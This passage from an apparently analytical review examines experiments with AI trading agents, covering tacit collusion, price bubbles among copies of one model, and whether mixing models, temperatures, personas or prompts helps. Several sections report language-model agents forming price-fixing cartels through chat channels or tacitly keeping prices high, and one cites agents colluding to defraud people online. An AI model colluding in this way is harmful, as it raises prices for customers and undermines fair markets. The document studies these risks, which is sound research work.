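Some of this would carry over to shares, but the main correcting force, carriers filling up, would not. A share is nearly always for sale at some price, so only the price can put buyers off. Even higher prices may not deter buyers who expect the rise to continue, as the copies did in Saxena and colleagues' bubbles. Share purchases also accumulate, because a fund still owns what it bought yesterday, whereas a shipper chooses carriers afresh each morning.

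### Why a cartel needs a threat

Copies that rush to buy the same asset drive the price up against themselves, and each would earn more if they all bought less. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, work this out for two traders in a version of Kyle's market. Both know what an asset is worth, and the price moves with total orders, which include random ones from noise traders. A cartel of the two would order about a quarter less than two competitors. If each competitor's average profit is 100, their formulas give the following profits:

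| Behavior | Average profit per period |
|---|---|
| Both compete | 100 each |
| Both hold back as a cartel | 112.5 each |
| One holds back, the other cheats by ordering more | 84.4 for the one who holds back, 126.6 for the cheater |

A trader who cheats earns an extra 14.1 in profit once. If the other trader responds by competing from then on, the cheater loses 12.5 in every later period. This threat is enough to deter a trader who values next period's profit at least 53% as much as this period's. Without the threat, cheating is always more profitable, so the cartel should collapse.

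Low trading is weak evidence of a cartel because it can also come from a simple misjudgment. Suppose a trader alone in the market would order 100 shares. If two traders each wrongly expect the other to order 100, the best response for each is to order 50. Together they order 100, the same as a cartel would, although neither is cooperating or making threats.

Tran and Yu test for the threat directly. They copy a running market, including all the random draws still to come, and force one trader in the copy to cheat for one period. Apart from small irregularities in how the models run, any later difference between the other trader's behavior in the copy and in the original must be a response to the cheating.

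### Learning algorithms that trade in step

The AI speculators that Dou and colleagues studied were Q-learning algorithms, not language models. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, reports that the threat of punishment kept them trading cautiously when there was little noise trading, and a shared learning flaw had the same effect when there was a lot. At levels in between, the algorithms did not collude.

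Tran and Yu ran the cheating test on their own Q-learning traders. At one level of noise, the traders had moved 86% of the way from competitive to cartel-sized orders, yet when one cheated, the other did not react and the cheater profited. The effect disappeared when the algorithms also updated their estimates for actions they had not taken, so it depended on a detail of how they learned. With much less noise, the other trader did react, but too weakly to make cheating unprofitable. These results support a learning flaw as the explanation more clearly than they support punishment.

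A later paper by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, comes closer to coordinated accumulation. Its speculators can anticipate how their trades will affect later prices. In Goldstein's summary of the simulations, they respond to good news by buying together until the price is well above fundamental value, and then sell together. They do this without communicating. The scheme depends on investors who buy because the price has risen, which gives the speculators someone to sell to. It also depends on limits that keep the traders who would normally bet against a bubble from ending it.

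Goldstein argues that such experiments are more convincing than laboratory studies of people, since an algorithm has no information about whether it is in a laboratory. But a Q-learner learns its strategy entirely from the market it trained in, and a real market would have different opponents and keep changing. The results are also weak evidence about language models, which start with habits learned from text and may never try most of the actions a Q-learner tries.

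### Do language models punish cheating?

In the trading market, Tran and Yu found no sign that language-model traders punish cheating unless instructed to. They ran 24 tests in which the traders could see each other's orders, and in none was the response to cheating significantly above zero. Models instructed to punish did respond clearly, which shows that the test can detect punishment. The traders also earned no more than they would have by competing, so they had no cartel to protect by punishing cheaters.

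Some of these markets would still have looked like cartels to an outside observer. Noise trading hides an informed trader's orders, so the trader should order four times as much in a deep market that has four times the noise trading of a thin one. A pair of Qwen3-8B copies barely adjusted, ordering 0.80 times the asset's value in the thin market and 0.93 times in the deep one. On a scale where 0 is competition and 1 is a cartel, the pair scored −5.1 in the thin market and 1.4 in the deep one. GPT-5.5, which reasons before it answers, scored close to 0 in both.

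The evidence of collusion is stronger when language models set product prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that models kept prices above the competitive level without being told to collude or exchanging messages. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, got a similar result with copies of DeepSeek-R1 that interacted only through the market. Two copies told to maximize long-run profit charged 22% above the competitive price. Two copies told to care only about the present charged the competitive price, so the higher prices seem to depend on looking ahead. When one seller had less access to the other's past prices, the excess fell to 7%, as one would expect if collusion requires sellers to watch each other.

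The excess also shrank as the number of sellers grew, from 36% with three copies to 11% with four and 3% with five. If trading is similar, tacit collusion among a hundred copies is unlikely, although a hundred copies can buy in parallel as easily as two.

Keppo and colleagues measure prices rather than punishment because high prices harm customers whatever the cause. That is a reasonable way to measure harm, but the cause affects which remedy will work. Hiding rivals' prices could break up a cartel that relies on punishment, but it wouldn't help when two copies of a model both overestimate what customers will pay. In *LLM Collusion*, Cao and Hu (2026) study a theoretical case of this kind, in which two sellers use the same model and so have the same built-in bias.

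Part of Fish and colleagues' evidence for punishment was that a seller's price tended to follow its rival's previous price. Tran and Yu found the same pattern in a model that had no reason to punish a rival, because it was told to consider only the current period. In their forced test, however, GPT-5.2 matched a 10% price cut in full, whereas a seller maximizing current profit would have matched only about 37% of it. Even so, only two of GPT-5.2's eight markets reached cartel-like prices.

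Training can also create a cartel that nobody intended. Tran and Yu trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, to sell against different rivals:

| Rival in training | What the model learned | Two copies paired afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | A fixed markup over cost | Prices near the competitive level |
| A seller that copies its last price | To keep prices high and ignore cuts | About 1.5 times competitive profit, but cheating pays |
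| A seller that often undercuts it | To match price cuts | About 1.5 times competitive profit in the main run; a 10% cut loses money in four of nine runs |

The model trained against an undercutting rival learned to match price cuts simply because doing so was profitable. When it competed against a copy of itself, this matching could make undercutting unprofitable. Two firms that bought the same trained agent could therefore end up with a working but weak cartel, because price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable.

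Agents running on the same model can make opposite choices when they are in different positions. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five firms of different sizes, all running on GPT-4, decided how much to produce. The larger firms produced less than they would have in competition, which the paper describes as tacit collusion, while the smallest produced more and benefited from the higher price.

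### High prices without collusion

Struski and colleagues object more broadly to treating prices above the competitive level, or sellers who undercut each other in tiny steps, as evidence of a cartel, as studies of collusion often do. Both patterns appeared in their double auctions, where prices ended above the competitive level with Gemini 3.1 Pro and below it with GPT-5.4. The traders bargained slowly, in one-cent steps, and left many profitable trades undone. This is a simpler explanation for the prices than a cartel of sellers in the first market and a cartel of buyers in the second.

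This objection is weaker against Keppo and colleagues, because they first checked that their model could find the competitive price to within 5%. It applies more strongly to studies without such a check and to any claim about trading that rests on prices alone.

### When agents can exchange messages

Explicit agreement is easier to identify because the messages are on record. *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents* gave sellers in simulated auctions an optional chat channel and a single instruction, to maximize their total profit. Models from every major developer repeatedly used the channel to form cartels and set minimum prices. One seller proposed that everyone ask for 63 in the next round and that nobody undercut that price. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), sellers who could message each other colluded more than those who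 could not.

Tran and Yu let Qwen3-8B traders send one message per period, and about 80% of the messages proposed acting together. But none contained a threat, and when one trader cheated, the other did nothing about it, so the proposals alone do not show a cartel. Messages may have mattered more in the auctions because a seller can name a price and see at once whether rivals keep to it. In Kyle's market, random orders hide most of what the other trader does, although Tran and Yu found no punishment even when they made orders visible.

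Ren and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Collude Online*, studied malicious agents that cooperated to defraud people on social platforms. Their results are evidence about what agents can do when they are already working together, not about whether ordinary trading agents would start colluding.

### Institutional holdings

Large investment managers in the United States must report their shareholdings every quarter on Form 13F. In *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, Meng and Chen (2026) used all of these filings from 2013 to 2024, covering 99.5 million holdings and 10,957 managers, to ask whether AI makes investors more alike and markets more fragile.

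The filings do not record what software, if any, a manager used. Meng and Chen estimate from how much managers' holdings converged that about 70% of institutions had adopted AI, so this figure can't also be evidence that AI caused the convergence. Holdings might have converged because more managers followed the same index, or because a few technology companies came to dominate the market.

To isolate the effect of AI, Meng and Chen use a shift-share instrument, which predicts each manager's adoption from things the manager did not choose during the period. It combines how receptive the manager was to technology beforehand with how much all the other managers converged. The instrument predicts adoption fairly well (F = 22.7, where 10 is a common minimum). But it isolates the effect of AI only if technology-minded managers would have changed their holdings in the same way as everyone else without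 AI. That might not hold, since they may also have been quicker to buy the same data and risk software. The instrument also includes other managers' convergence, so anything that made the whole industry more alike could look like an effect of AI.

Meng and Chen also compared how widely returns varied within each group of managers. Among those they class as human-driven, the spread was 41% larger in periods of stress than in calm ones. Among AI-driven managers it was only 8% larger, which is not statistically significant. This fits the idea that AI-driven managers share their errors in both calm and stressful periods. However, the data are quarterly and include few crises, so the test could easily miss a real change.

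Their main estimate is that AI makes extreme losses 18% to 54% larger. It comes from a formula, not from a comparison of actual losses:

loss multiplier = 1 / (1 − r), where r = (AI share × signal correlation × feedback) / price impact

This has the same form as the selling multiplier 1 / (1 − k). Meng and Chen put the AI share at 0.70, the correlation between AI managers' signals at 0.60, and the feedback from prices to fundamental value at 0.28. The product of these is about 0.12. For r to be 0.15 or 0.35, the ends of their range, price impact has to be about 0.78 or 0.34 respectively, so the size of the result depends heavily on price impact.

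Unexpectedly, a smaller price impact makes the multiplier in this formula larger, whereas in Saurabh Kohli's formula sales do more damage when they move the price further. Meng and Chen describe the fall in price impact as AI eroding market depth, but they define price impact as the inverse of depth, so a fall should mean a deeper market.

Most of the filings also predate ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so "AI" here mainly means older trading software. Even a clean estimate would reveal little about copies of one language model. Records from the 3,505 Qwen3-235B agents that traded real cryptocurrency would be more useful, because those agents are known to share a model. Adding up their balances would give their joint stake in each token.

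## Whether mixing different models helps

An obvious remedy for markets full of agents built on the same model is to have different models trade with one another. This could make traders' decisions less correlated, so that fewer of them buy or sell at the same moment. It could also reduce mispricing and make a market's outcome more predictable from one run to the next.

These effects don't have to come together. Three of the forecasting markets that Saxena and colleagues ran, in which six traders forecast the price of an asset worth 60, show how far apart they can be:

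| Six traders | Similarity of forecasts | Pricing | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash copies | Identical | Always exactly 60 | Same result every time |
| Qwen3-14B copies | More than half of the squared error is common to all six | Average price 255 | Bubble in 20 of 20 runs |
| Six different models | 41% of the squared error is common to all six | Bubbles in some runs, prices near 60 in others | Bubble in 26 of 50 runs |

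The most similar traders produced the best prices, and the least predictable market was the diverse one.

Mixing models also changes which traders are in the market, so its effect is easy to misread. If three Gemini-3-Flash agents replace three of the six Qwen3-14B copies, bubbles may become rarer just because fewer traders extrapolate. In that case, replacing all six copies would work even better. A fairer test compares the mixed market with the average result of an all-Gemini-3-Flash market and an all-Qwen3-14B market. This keeps average ability the same and changes only whether the models trade together or apart.

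### Six models in one market

Saxena's mixed market contained two models that always formed bubbles among their own copies (Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think) and two whose prices fluctuated without bubbles (Gemma and R1-Llama, one of the small DeepSeek models). The other two, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini, had kept the price at or very near 60. The researchers ran this market 50 times, changing only the random draws.

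| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Bubble, with large swings only in the first 25 periods | 30% |
| Bubble, with large swings only in the last 25 periods | 12% |
| Bubble, with large swings in both halves | 10% |
| No bubble, but some volatility | 18% |
| No bubble and very little volatility | 30% |

Since two of the six models form bubbles on their own, single-model markets of the same six would have bubbles a third of the time. The mixed market had them 52% of the time. If the true rate were one third, 26 or more bubbles in 50 runs would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. So in this case, mixing the models made bubbles more frequent than keeping them apart. (The count ignores how large the bubbles were, and a market made up entirely of Qwen3-14B would still have had more of them.)

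Lower temperatures did not make the result more predictable. Bubbles formed in 11 of 20 runs at a temperature of 0.3 and in 7 of 17 at 0.7. The late bubbles appeared only at a temperature of 1 and may therefore depend on chance variation in the models' answers. They followed 25 fairly calm periods, so a supervisor who watched the first half of one of those runs would have had little warning.

The forecasts were still far from independent. If six forecasters make independent errors of equal size that average zero, the common error is a sixth of the total, or 17%. The six models' common error was 41% of the total, which makes them equivalent to about 2.4 independent forecasters. That is close to the estimates for panels of different models that judged text. The 41% mostly reflects the runs with bubbles, because errors in those runs are much larger.

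Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini must have raised their forecasts during some of the bubbles. If both had kept forecasting 60, the price could not have risen above about 657, even if the other four had forecast the maximum of 1,000 (Saxena and colleagues put the limit at 654.5). The highest prices were well above either figure.

### A newcomer among five trend-followers

To see how a calm model comes to join a bubble, the researchers put one Gemini-3-Flash or GPT-5 Mini agent in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B. Bubbles formed in every run. The newcomer adapted in a few steps:

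1. It starts by forecasting 60, while the copies extrapolate the first rises in the price.
2. The price follows the copies, because the newcomer makes only one of the six forecasts. If the copies forecast 100 and the newcomer 60, the price is about 92. It would be 98 if all six forecast 100.
3. The newcomer stops earning. A perfect forecast earns 1,300 points and an error of 7 or more earns nothing, so a forecast of 60 is worthless when the price is 92. The next prompt reports the earnings.
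4. The newcomer changes its method. GPT-5 Mini moved to a blend of fundamental value and trend, and later relied on the trend alone. Gemini-3-Flash soon began to predict what the other traders would forecast, and based its own forecast on that.
5. The newcomer's higher forecasts now raise the price as well, and no trader is left to pull it towards 60.

A newcomer that kept forecasting 60 would have strongly restrained the bubble. When all six traders extrapolate, the gap between the price and 60 can sustain itself if they expect it to grow by 5% per period. If one of the six always forecasts 60, the gap is only five-sixths as large, and the other five have to expect 26% growth for their forecasts to come true. With two such traders, the remaining four have to expect 57.5%. But traders who keep forecasting 60 earn nothing while the bubble lasts.

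The design probably exaggerates the pressure to join in. Agents earned points only for accurate forecasts, so they could not profit from believing that the price was too high. A trader who owned the asset and valued it at 60 could gain by selling it for 300, even if the price rose further the next day.

The two newcomers affected the bubbles differently:

| Sixth trader | Periods to reach the peak | Periods to fall to half the peak | Newcomer's earnings per period | Each copy's earnings per period |
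|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 6.1 | 5.9 | 535.5 | 387.9 |
| Another Qwen3-14B copy | 6.6 | 8.6 | No newcomer | Not reported |
| GPT-5 Mini | 9.2 | 9.2 | 320.1 | 405.8 |

Saxena and colleagues conclude that Gemini-3-Flash sharpened the swings and GPT-5 Mini dampened them. That fits the numbers, although Gemini had only a small effect on the rise and mainly made the price fall faster. Sharper swings don't necessarily mean worse mispricing, since with GPT-5 Mini the price rose more slowly but also took longest to come down.

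Gemini-3-Flash earned more than the copies around it, while GPT-5 Mini earned less. The researchers describe Gemini as exploiting the copies, which is a little misleading. Each agent's earnings depended only on its own accuracy, so Gemini took no points from the others, and the copies' slightly lower earnings probably reflect a price that was harder to forecast. Gemini also had an advantage most traders would lack. It sometimes referred to the formula that sets the price, which was not in its instructions, so it had presumably learned the formula from descriptions of the original experiment.

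The new model was more capable than the copy it replaced, so these markets don't isolate the effect of diversity. But they show that a model's behavior among copies of itself poorly predicts its behavior among other models.

### Mixed markets with buying and selling

In auctions, traders who think the price is too high can sell. Henning and colleagues ran an early mixed auction market in 2025, with four agents on each of the six models they had also tested separately. The 24 agents traded the share worth 14. In two of the three runs, the price stayed near 14. In the third, a bubble formed that resembled those of human traders but had a lower peak.

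The mean squared mispricing was 5.9 with mixed models, compared with an average of 9.0 for the six single-model markets. The comparison is fair because every model had the same weight in both figures. Mixing seems to have helped, but some of the gain arises only because the score squares the error. Suppose half the traders would price the share 10 too high on their own, the other half would price it correctly, and the market price ends up midway. The mixed market's error is then 5 and its score is 25, while the two groups' separate scores of 100 and 0 average 50.

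The six models' typical errors ranged from about 0.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 5.1 for GPT-3.5. If the price in the mixed market were the average of the prices the six would have produced alone, it would score roughly 4 to 6. The mixed market's score of 5.9 is therefore about what we would expect if each model pulled the price towards its own usual level. With only three runs, one of which had a bubble, the score could easily have been much higher or lower.

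Averaging helps traders most when some price too high and others too low. In these markets, Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to price the share too low and Grok-2 too high, so their errors could have offset each other. Two models that both overprice the share would settle on a price between their two estimates, which would still be too high.

Ouyang and Sui ran two-model markets with twelve agents on each model. They report averages for each model across the mixed markets it took part in, including these:

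| Model | Squared mispricing among its own copies | Squared mispricing in mixed markets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 113.8 | 99.8 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 106.0 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 49.7 | 33.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.5 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.05 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.001 | 2.0 |

Seven of the fourteen models scored below 5 among their own copies, and six of those had worse prices in mixed markets. Of the seven with higher scores, five had better prices in mixed markets. Both results would be expected from mixing accurate models with less accurate ones. For example, the market that paired GPT-4o Mini with DeepSeek V3 had much less mispricing than GPT-4o Mini alone, but a larger share of DeepSeek agents might have lowered it further.

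Averaged over all fourteen models, squared mispricing fell from 25.4 in single-model markets to 19.8 in mixed ones. If each model had been paired once with every other, and the price had always settled midway between the prices the two would have produced alone, the average would have been about 19, assuming that all the models err in the same direction. This is only a rough check because the paper doesn't give results for each pair, but it suggests that mixing did little beyond averaging the models' errors.

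In many of the mixed markets, mispricing was between the levels seen with each model alone, but in some it was about as high as with the worse model. Ouyang and Sui suggest that speculative agents can draw more rational ones into overvaluing the share, much as the Qwen copies drew in the newcomers.

The trading rules may offer a simpler explanation. Agents could not sell shares they didn't own or borrow money to buy more. Twelve accurate agents began with 48 shares between them. If they sold all of them while the price was too high, they could not push it down further, and the twelve agents that overvalued the share would have set the price among themselves. This could have happened without the accurate agents changing their forecasts. Their forecasts and remaining shares would show which explanation is right.

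Accurate pricing was not especially profitable in Henning's mixed markets. Agents running Mistral Large finished with the most, 690 units on average, and agents running Grok-2 with the least, 669. GPT-4o agents had priced the share almost perfectly when they traded only with each other, but in the mixed markets they finished with 671, slightly less than the 674 or so they would have had without trading.

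### Traders of unequal ability

The traders in these auctions all had the same information. When traders have different information, they also have to learn from one another's trades, and a mix of strong and weak models could make that harder. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, tested teams of three traders in prediction markets. In the easier versions, each trader learned privately whether a company's sales in one of three countries had passed a million. The traders then bet on whether the company's profits would reach a target, and the prompt told them how this depended on the three sales results.

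In the easiest version, the answer was yes if sales had passed a million in at least two countries. A trader who knows of one such country should move the price to 0.75. If the next trader knows of another, it can work out the first trader's information from that price and move the price to 1. In the hardest version, each trader knew the results for two countries, and the answer was yes only if exactly two had passed a million. All three had, so the first two traders should leave the price at 0.5, and the third should infer from this that the answer is no.

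Eight teams consisted of three copies of one model, and four teams mixed different models. The teams traded in 1,772 markets in January 2026. Galanis scored each market by the negative logarithm of the final price of the correct answer. The score is 0 for a price of 1, 0.69 for a price of 0.5, and very large for a price near 0.

Regressions then separated the effect of a team's average ability from the effect of the spread of ability within it. Both measures used the models' Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index scores, which ranged from 7 to 46. Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to changing the mix of models while holding average ability constant.

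| Outcome | Effect of one more point of average ability | Effect of one more point of spread |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error | −0.22 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Median error | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Error exceeded by the worst fifth of markets | −0.07 | −0.05 |
| Shares traded | −28 (not significant) | +22 (not significant) |
| Profit per trader, for a given ability of its own | −£11 | +£0.60 (not significant) |

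Average ability mattered mainly because more capable teams had fewer disastrous markets. A wider spread of ability within a team had a clear effect only on the worst markets, and that effect was small. The most unequal team had a spread of 16.8 points, which corresponds to an error about 0.9 lower at the threshold for the worst fifth of markets. Moving from the easiest version to the hardest raised the error at that threshold by almost 22.

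Even this small benefit is doubtful. Only four teams were mixed, and the test treats repeated markets with the same team as independent. The traders also took turns in a fixed order, and the last one determined the final price. In the most unequal team, the strongest model always traded first and the weakest last. A different order might have given a different result with the same mix of models.

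Spread of ability also misses other differences between models. Two equally able models from rival companies have a spread of zero, even if they make completely different mistakes. The study is therefore evidence about traders of unequal ability, and does not settle whether equally able but different models would do better than copies of one model.

Unequal ability had a much clearer effect on who made money. A trader earned about £14 more for each extra point of its own ability and £11 less for each extra point in its team's average. In the most unequal team, Gemini 3 Flash scored 31 points higher than Qwen3-8B, which implies a profit gap of over £400 on a starting balance of £1,000. Mixing models can therefore transfer a lot of money from weak traders to strong ones without making the price noticeably more accurate.

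In April 2026, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in three single-model teams and one mixed team. In the hardest version, 17% of these markets ended within 0.1 of the correct price, compared with 19% for all the January teams. But the share with a confidently wrong price fell from 30% to 10%, and the share that ended close to 0.5 rose from 38% to 66%.

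### How much to rely on diversity

The statistical argument for mixing models is that errors specific to one model family partly cancel when several families trade together, provided those errors are independent. Mixing also reduces the risk that every market has a bubble when nobody knows in advance which models will misprice an asset. If ten markets in a row all run on one model chosen at random from Saxena's six, there is a 1 in 3 chance that all ten have bubbles. With the mixed market, the chance is about 1 in 700, assuming independent runs. However, the expected number of bubbles rises from 3.3 to 5.2.

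Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much damage bubbles do. Occasional bubbles may do little if investors and banks can recover between them, but ten in a row could be ruinous. A regulator who knew that Gemini-3-Flash prices an asset correctly would have no reason to mix it with other models, but it is much harder to know in advance which model will price a real company correctly.

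Mixing models does not protect against errors that all the models share, and rival models share many of their errors on tests. Traders on different models can also read the same false report. In Saurabh Kohli's simulations, having more providers did not help against shared false reports, but a few traders with a separate source of information might have helped.

Differences between models can also disappear as they trade. The formula for several families treats the correlation between them as fixed, but Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini became more like the majority as soon as their own forecasts stopped earning points. The correlation therefore depends on what the market rewards, and it may rise in a bubble, when independent judgment would be most useful. A regulator who only counted the models in use would miss this change, because the count would still be six after all the models had started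 following the trend.

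## Whether different prompts, personas or randomness help

A trading firm can make its agents differ without paying for a second model by raising the temperature, assigning personas or writing different instructions for each copy. Some of these changes only add random variation to a copy's decisions, which mostly averages out in a large market. Others change the rule the copy follows.

### Noise among a thousand copies

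Suppose 1,000 copies of a model all chase trends. After a price rise, each decides to buy 10 shares, although the asset is worth no more than before. Software then adds an independent random amount to each order, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 20 shares. The orders now vary widely, and about three in ten become sales. But the average of the 1,000 random amounts has a standard deviation of only 20/√1,000, or about 0.6 shares, so the average order is still close to 10.

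Now suppose the firm instead tells some of the copies to be contrarians, who sell 10 shares after a rise:

| Traders | Average order after the rise |
|---|---|
| 1,000 trend-followers | Buy 10 |
| 1,000 trend-followers with added noise | Buy 10, give or take 0.6 |
| 700 trend-followers and 300 contrarians | Buy 4 |
| 500 trend-followers and 500 contrarians | 0 |

Noise can also make a market look more diverse than it is. Suppose the part of the order common to all copies has a standard deviation of 10 shares from round to round, and each copy's own noise has a standard deviation of 5. The correlation between two copies is then 100/(100 + 25), or 0.8. Raising the noise to 20 cuts the correlation to 100/(100 + 400), or 0.2, and raises the limit on the effective number of traders from 1.25 to 5. But the risk floor, which is the correlation multiplied by the variance of a single order, is 100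 in both cases. The correlation falls only because each copy trades more erratically, and the common part still moves the price as much as before.

Different trading rules don't always offset each other. Trend-followers and contrarians react in opposite ways to a price rise, but both may sell after reading the same false report. If the shared rule was a good one, such as buying when the price is below fundamental value, offsetting it makes prices less accurate.

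Noise matters more in small groups, because the average of six independent disturbances still varies 41% as much as a single one. It can also matter when many traders would otherwise cross the same threshold at once, but changing the rule may work better even then. In Saurabh Kohli's simulated market, strong noise in the agents' views made sell-offs slightly worse, while varying clients' risk limits roughly halved them.

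### What temperature changes

To apply a temperature T, software raises the probability of each possible next word to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. Take a model that names Paris 80% of the time and Tokyo 20% of the time at a temperature of 1:

| Temperature | Paris | Tokyo | Chance that two copies agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94% | 6% | 89% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 68% |
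| 2 | 67% | 33% | 56% |

Copies agree less often at a higher temperature, which helps when they need to choose differently and hurts when they need to match. But the most likely answer, such as Paris, stays the same at every temperature. Models that reason before answering also make many random draws as they reason, but differently worded reasoning can still lead to the same answer.

Ballestero and colleagues repeated their agreement experiment with ten models at the lowest and highest temperatures each allowed. In all three versions of the task, copies agreed more often at the lowest temperature and less often at the highest, but only the increases were statistically significant. Copies were still worse than people at choosing differently and better at choosing the same. Some models had to be left out because they produced unintelligible text at extreme temperatures, which would prevent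 a trading agent from placing a valid order.

In the forecasting markets that Saxena and colleagues ran, the main results held across different temperatures and memory lengths (how many of its own past answers an agent could see). One would expect this if bubbles come from a shared way of forecasting.

Changing how the copies forecast had a much larger effect. For example, Qwen3-14B stopped forming bubbles when it forecast without written reasoning. Encouraging agents to extrapolate non-linearly, such as by expecting a price rise to accelerate, also affected whether bubbles formed. This fits the agents' own explanations, since in runs with bubbles, few agents mentioned fundamental value and many used non-linear extrapolation.

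However, switching off the reasoning moved all the copies from one shared method to another that happened to be calmer, so they were no more diverse than before.

### Listing options before choosing

A more direct way to add randomness is to have a model list its options and then pick one at random. Ballestero and colleagues asked each model for 100 valid answers to a question, or as many as existed, and then asked it to choose one from its own list with equal probability. They compared these choices with the ones models made when they were simply trying to differ:

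| How the two players choose | Two copies agree | Two different models agree |
|---|---|---|
| Both try to differ | 27% | 9% |
| Both pick at random from their own lists | 12% | 4% |
| One tries to differ, the other picks at random | 4% | 3% |

Picking at random more than halved the agreement between copies, but the models' picks were not very random. Perfectly random picks from identical lists would agree just under 2% of the time on average, even with the short lists of months and letters included. A firm could avoid this weakness by having ordinary software make the random picks.

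Two copies of the same model did best when only one of them picked at random, rather than both. Ballestero and colleagues point out that this is partly because picking at random favors different answers from the other copy's method.

This could reduce crowding when a fund is choosing among many shares that look about equally good. An agreement rate of 12% is equivalent to choosing evenly among about eight shares, more than twice as many as at 27%. It would help much less with a decision to sell everything and hold cash, because that decision has only a few options and an agent that picks among them at random makes no use of its information about the market.

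### Personas and knowing who the partner is

Personas are a common way to make copies of a model behave more like a varied group of people. Ballestero and colleagues based 50 personas on the age, gender, ethnicity, occupation and education of randomly chosen human participants. The personas moved the models' answers closer to people's, but copies were still significantly worse at differing. Across all pairs of models, including pairs of different ones, personas made matching harder without making differing easier.

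A short demographic description seems to leave out most of what made people's answers so varied. A person's memories and interests may matter more than their age or job. For a trading agent, its goals and what it counts as a reason to buy probably matter more than demographic details.

Personas can still help in simulated markets, as the investor personas in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* did when there were only 200 agents.

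Telling the models that their partner was an identical copy barely helped them differ, and it raised agreement in the matching task by only 1.7 percentage points. Telling them that their partner was a person raised agreement by about 1 point in both tasks. None of these average changes was statistically significant.

The models' reasoning changed much more than their answers. In the differing task, models that knew they faced a copy wrote 36% more sentences of reasoning in total and discussed randomizing more often. DeepSeek-R1 went from about 179 sentences per answer to 294. But a model can recognize that it needs to choose randomly and still not do so, and a copy that reasons for longer may still reach the same conclusion as its partner.

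### Value investors, optimists and market makers

Instructions can directly change an agent's trading strategy. Lopez-Lira used GPT-4o for every language-model trader but gave each type its own system prompt. He instructed value investors to buy undervalued assets and sell overvalued ones, momentum traders to follow price trends, and market makers to quote both buy and sell prices.

To check that the prompts worked, Lopez-Lira varied the ratio of price to fundamental value from 0.1 to 3.5 and kept everything else the same. Agents prompted as value investors mostly bought below fundamental value and sold above it. Those prompted as momentum traders responded less to the ratio and more to recent price changes. The same model therefore followed clearly different trading rules under different prompts.

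In a draft paper from March 2025, three types of trader bought and sold an asset worth $28. A trader's use of market orders, which accept the best price available, is a rough sign of how eager it is to trade.

| Type | Decisions that were purchases | Use of market orders |
|---|---|---|
| Value investor | 2.1% | 26.4% |
| Contrarian | 34.2% | 82.5% |
| Optimist | 91.4% | 91.4% |

Different trading rules can offset each other only while traders on both sides can trade. In Lopez-Lira's market, the optimists believed the asset was worth $280, ten times the estimate they received. The price was still about $115 in round 16 of 20, when a value investor noted that the asset was overvalued and that its strategy was to sell. But it had no shares left and could not sell short (sell borrowed shares). The price ended near $28, the amount each share paid out at the close.

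Lopez-Lira concludes that the mix of trader types determines whether a market produces a bubble or underreacts to information. The two main price paths in the April 2025 version don't test this plausible claim, because both came from the same mix: two traders with default instructions, two optimists, two market makers and two speculators. Only the starting price differed. The price rose towards $28 when it started at $14, but stayed far above $28 for all 15 rounds when it started at $56.

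The two optimists may explain why overpricing was harder to correct. Varying their number while keeping the starting price fixed would test this. The outcome may also vary between runs, since Lopez-Lira's sample prompt comes from a market that started at $56 and fell to $28 after one round.

### Would traders choose different prompts?

In these markets, the experimenter chose how many agents were optimists and how many were value investors. In a real market, each agent's owner would write or choose its prompt, and the resulting mix might be much less varied.

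There are some reasons to expect variety. A pension fund that needs steady income has different goals from a day trader. An unusual strategy can also be profitable because few others use it. Lopez-Lira notes that how well a prompt works depends on the other prompts in the market.

But many owners may tell their agents to maximize profit, or keep the vendor's default prompt. Others may ask the model to write the prompt, in which case copies of the same model could write similar prompts.

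Owners may also abandon an unusual strategy just when it would help the market. Lopez-Lira's agents kept following their instructions even when they lost money, so the assigned differences lasted. Saxena and colleagues instructed their agents to maximize earnings, and Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini stopped forecasting fundamental value once that became unprofitable. An owner whose value-investing agent has missed the gains of a long bubble might make the same switch by rewriting its prompt.

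None of these experiments let traders choose their own prompts. Researchers could have owners, or the models themselves, write prompts for a series of markets and revise them after seeing the profits, then measure how similar the orders become. The 3,505 cryptocurrency agents that ran on Qwen3-235B could provide some evidence from real trading, because their users could edit the strategy instructions. Researchers could compare agents whose users changed the defaults with those whose users didn't.

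A different prompt doesn't guarantee a different rule. Prompts that told agents to follow the majority had little effect on three of the four models that Li, Wan and colleagues tested.

### One corrective prompt for everyone

Ouyang and Sui used prompts to correct agents' mistakes, not to make the agents differ from one another. For each of the twenty kinds of reasoning they had scored in agents' notes, they wrote one prompt that encouraged it and one that discouraged it. The discouraging prompts also directed agents towards fundamental value, statistical discipline and risk control. Every agent in a market received the same prompt.

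| Kind of reasoning | Result when encouraged | Result when discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| No added prompt | 16.96 | 16.96 |
| Believing that this time is different | 22.53 | 14.91 |
| Following price momentum | 22.28 | 15.44 |
| Buying an overpriced share to resell it | 22.02 | 15.44 |
| Extrapolating past prices | 20.15 (not significant) | 14.73 |
| Following the crowd | 17.06 (not significant) | 16.46 (not significant) |
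| Fearing losses more than valuing gains | 14.09 | 16.80 (not significant) |

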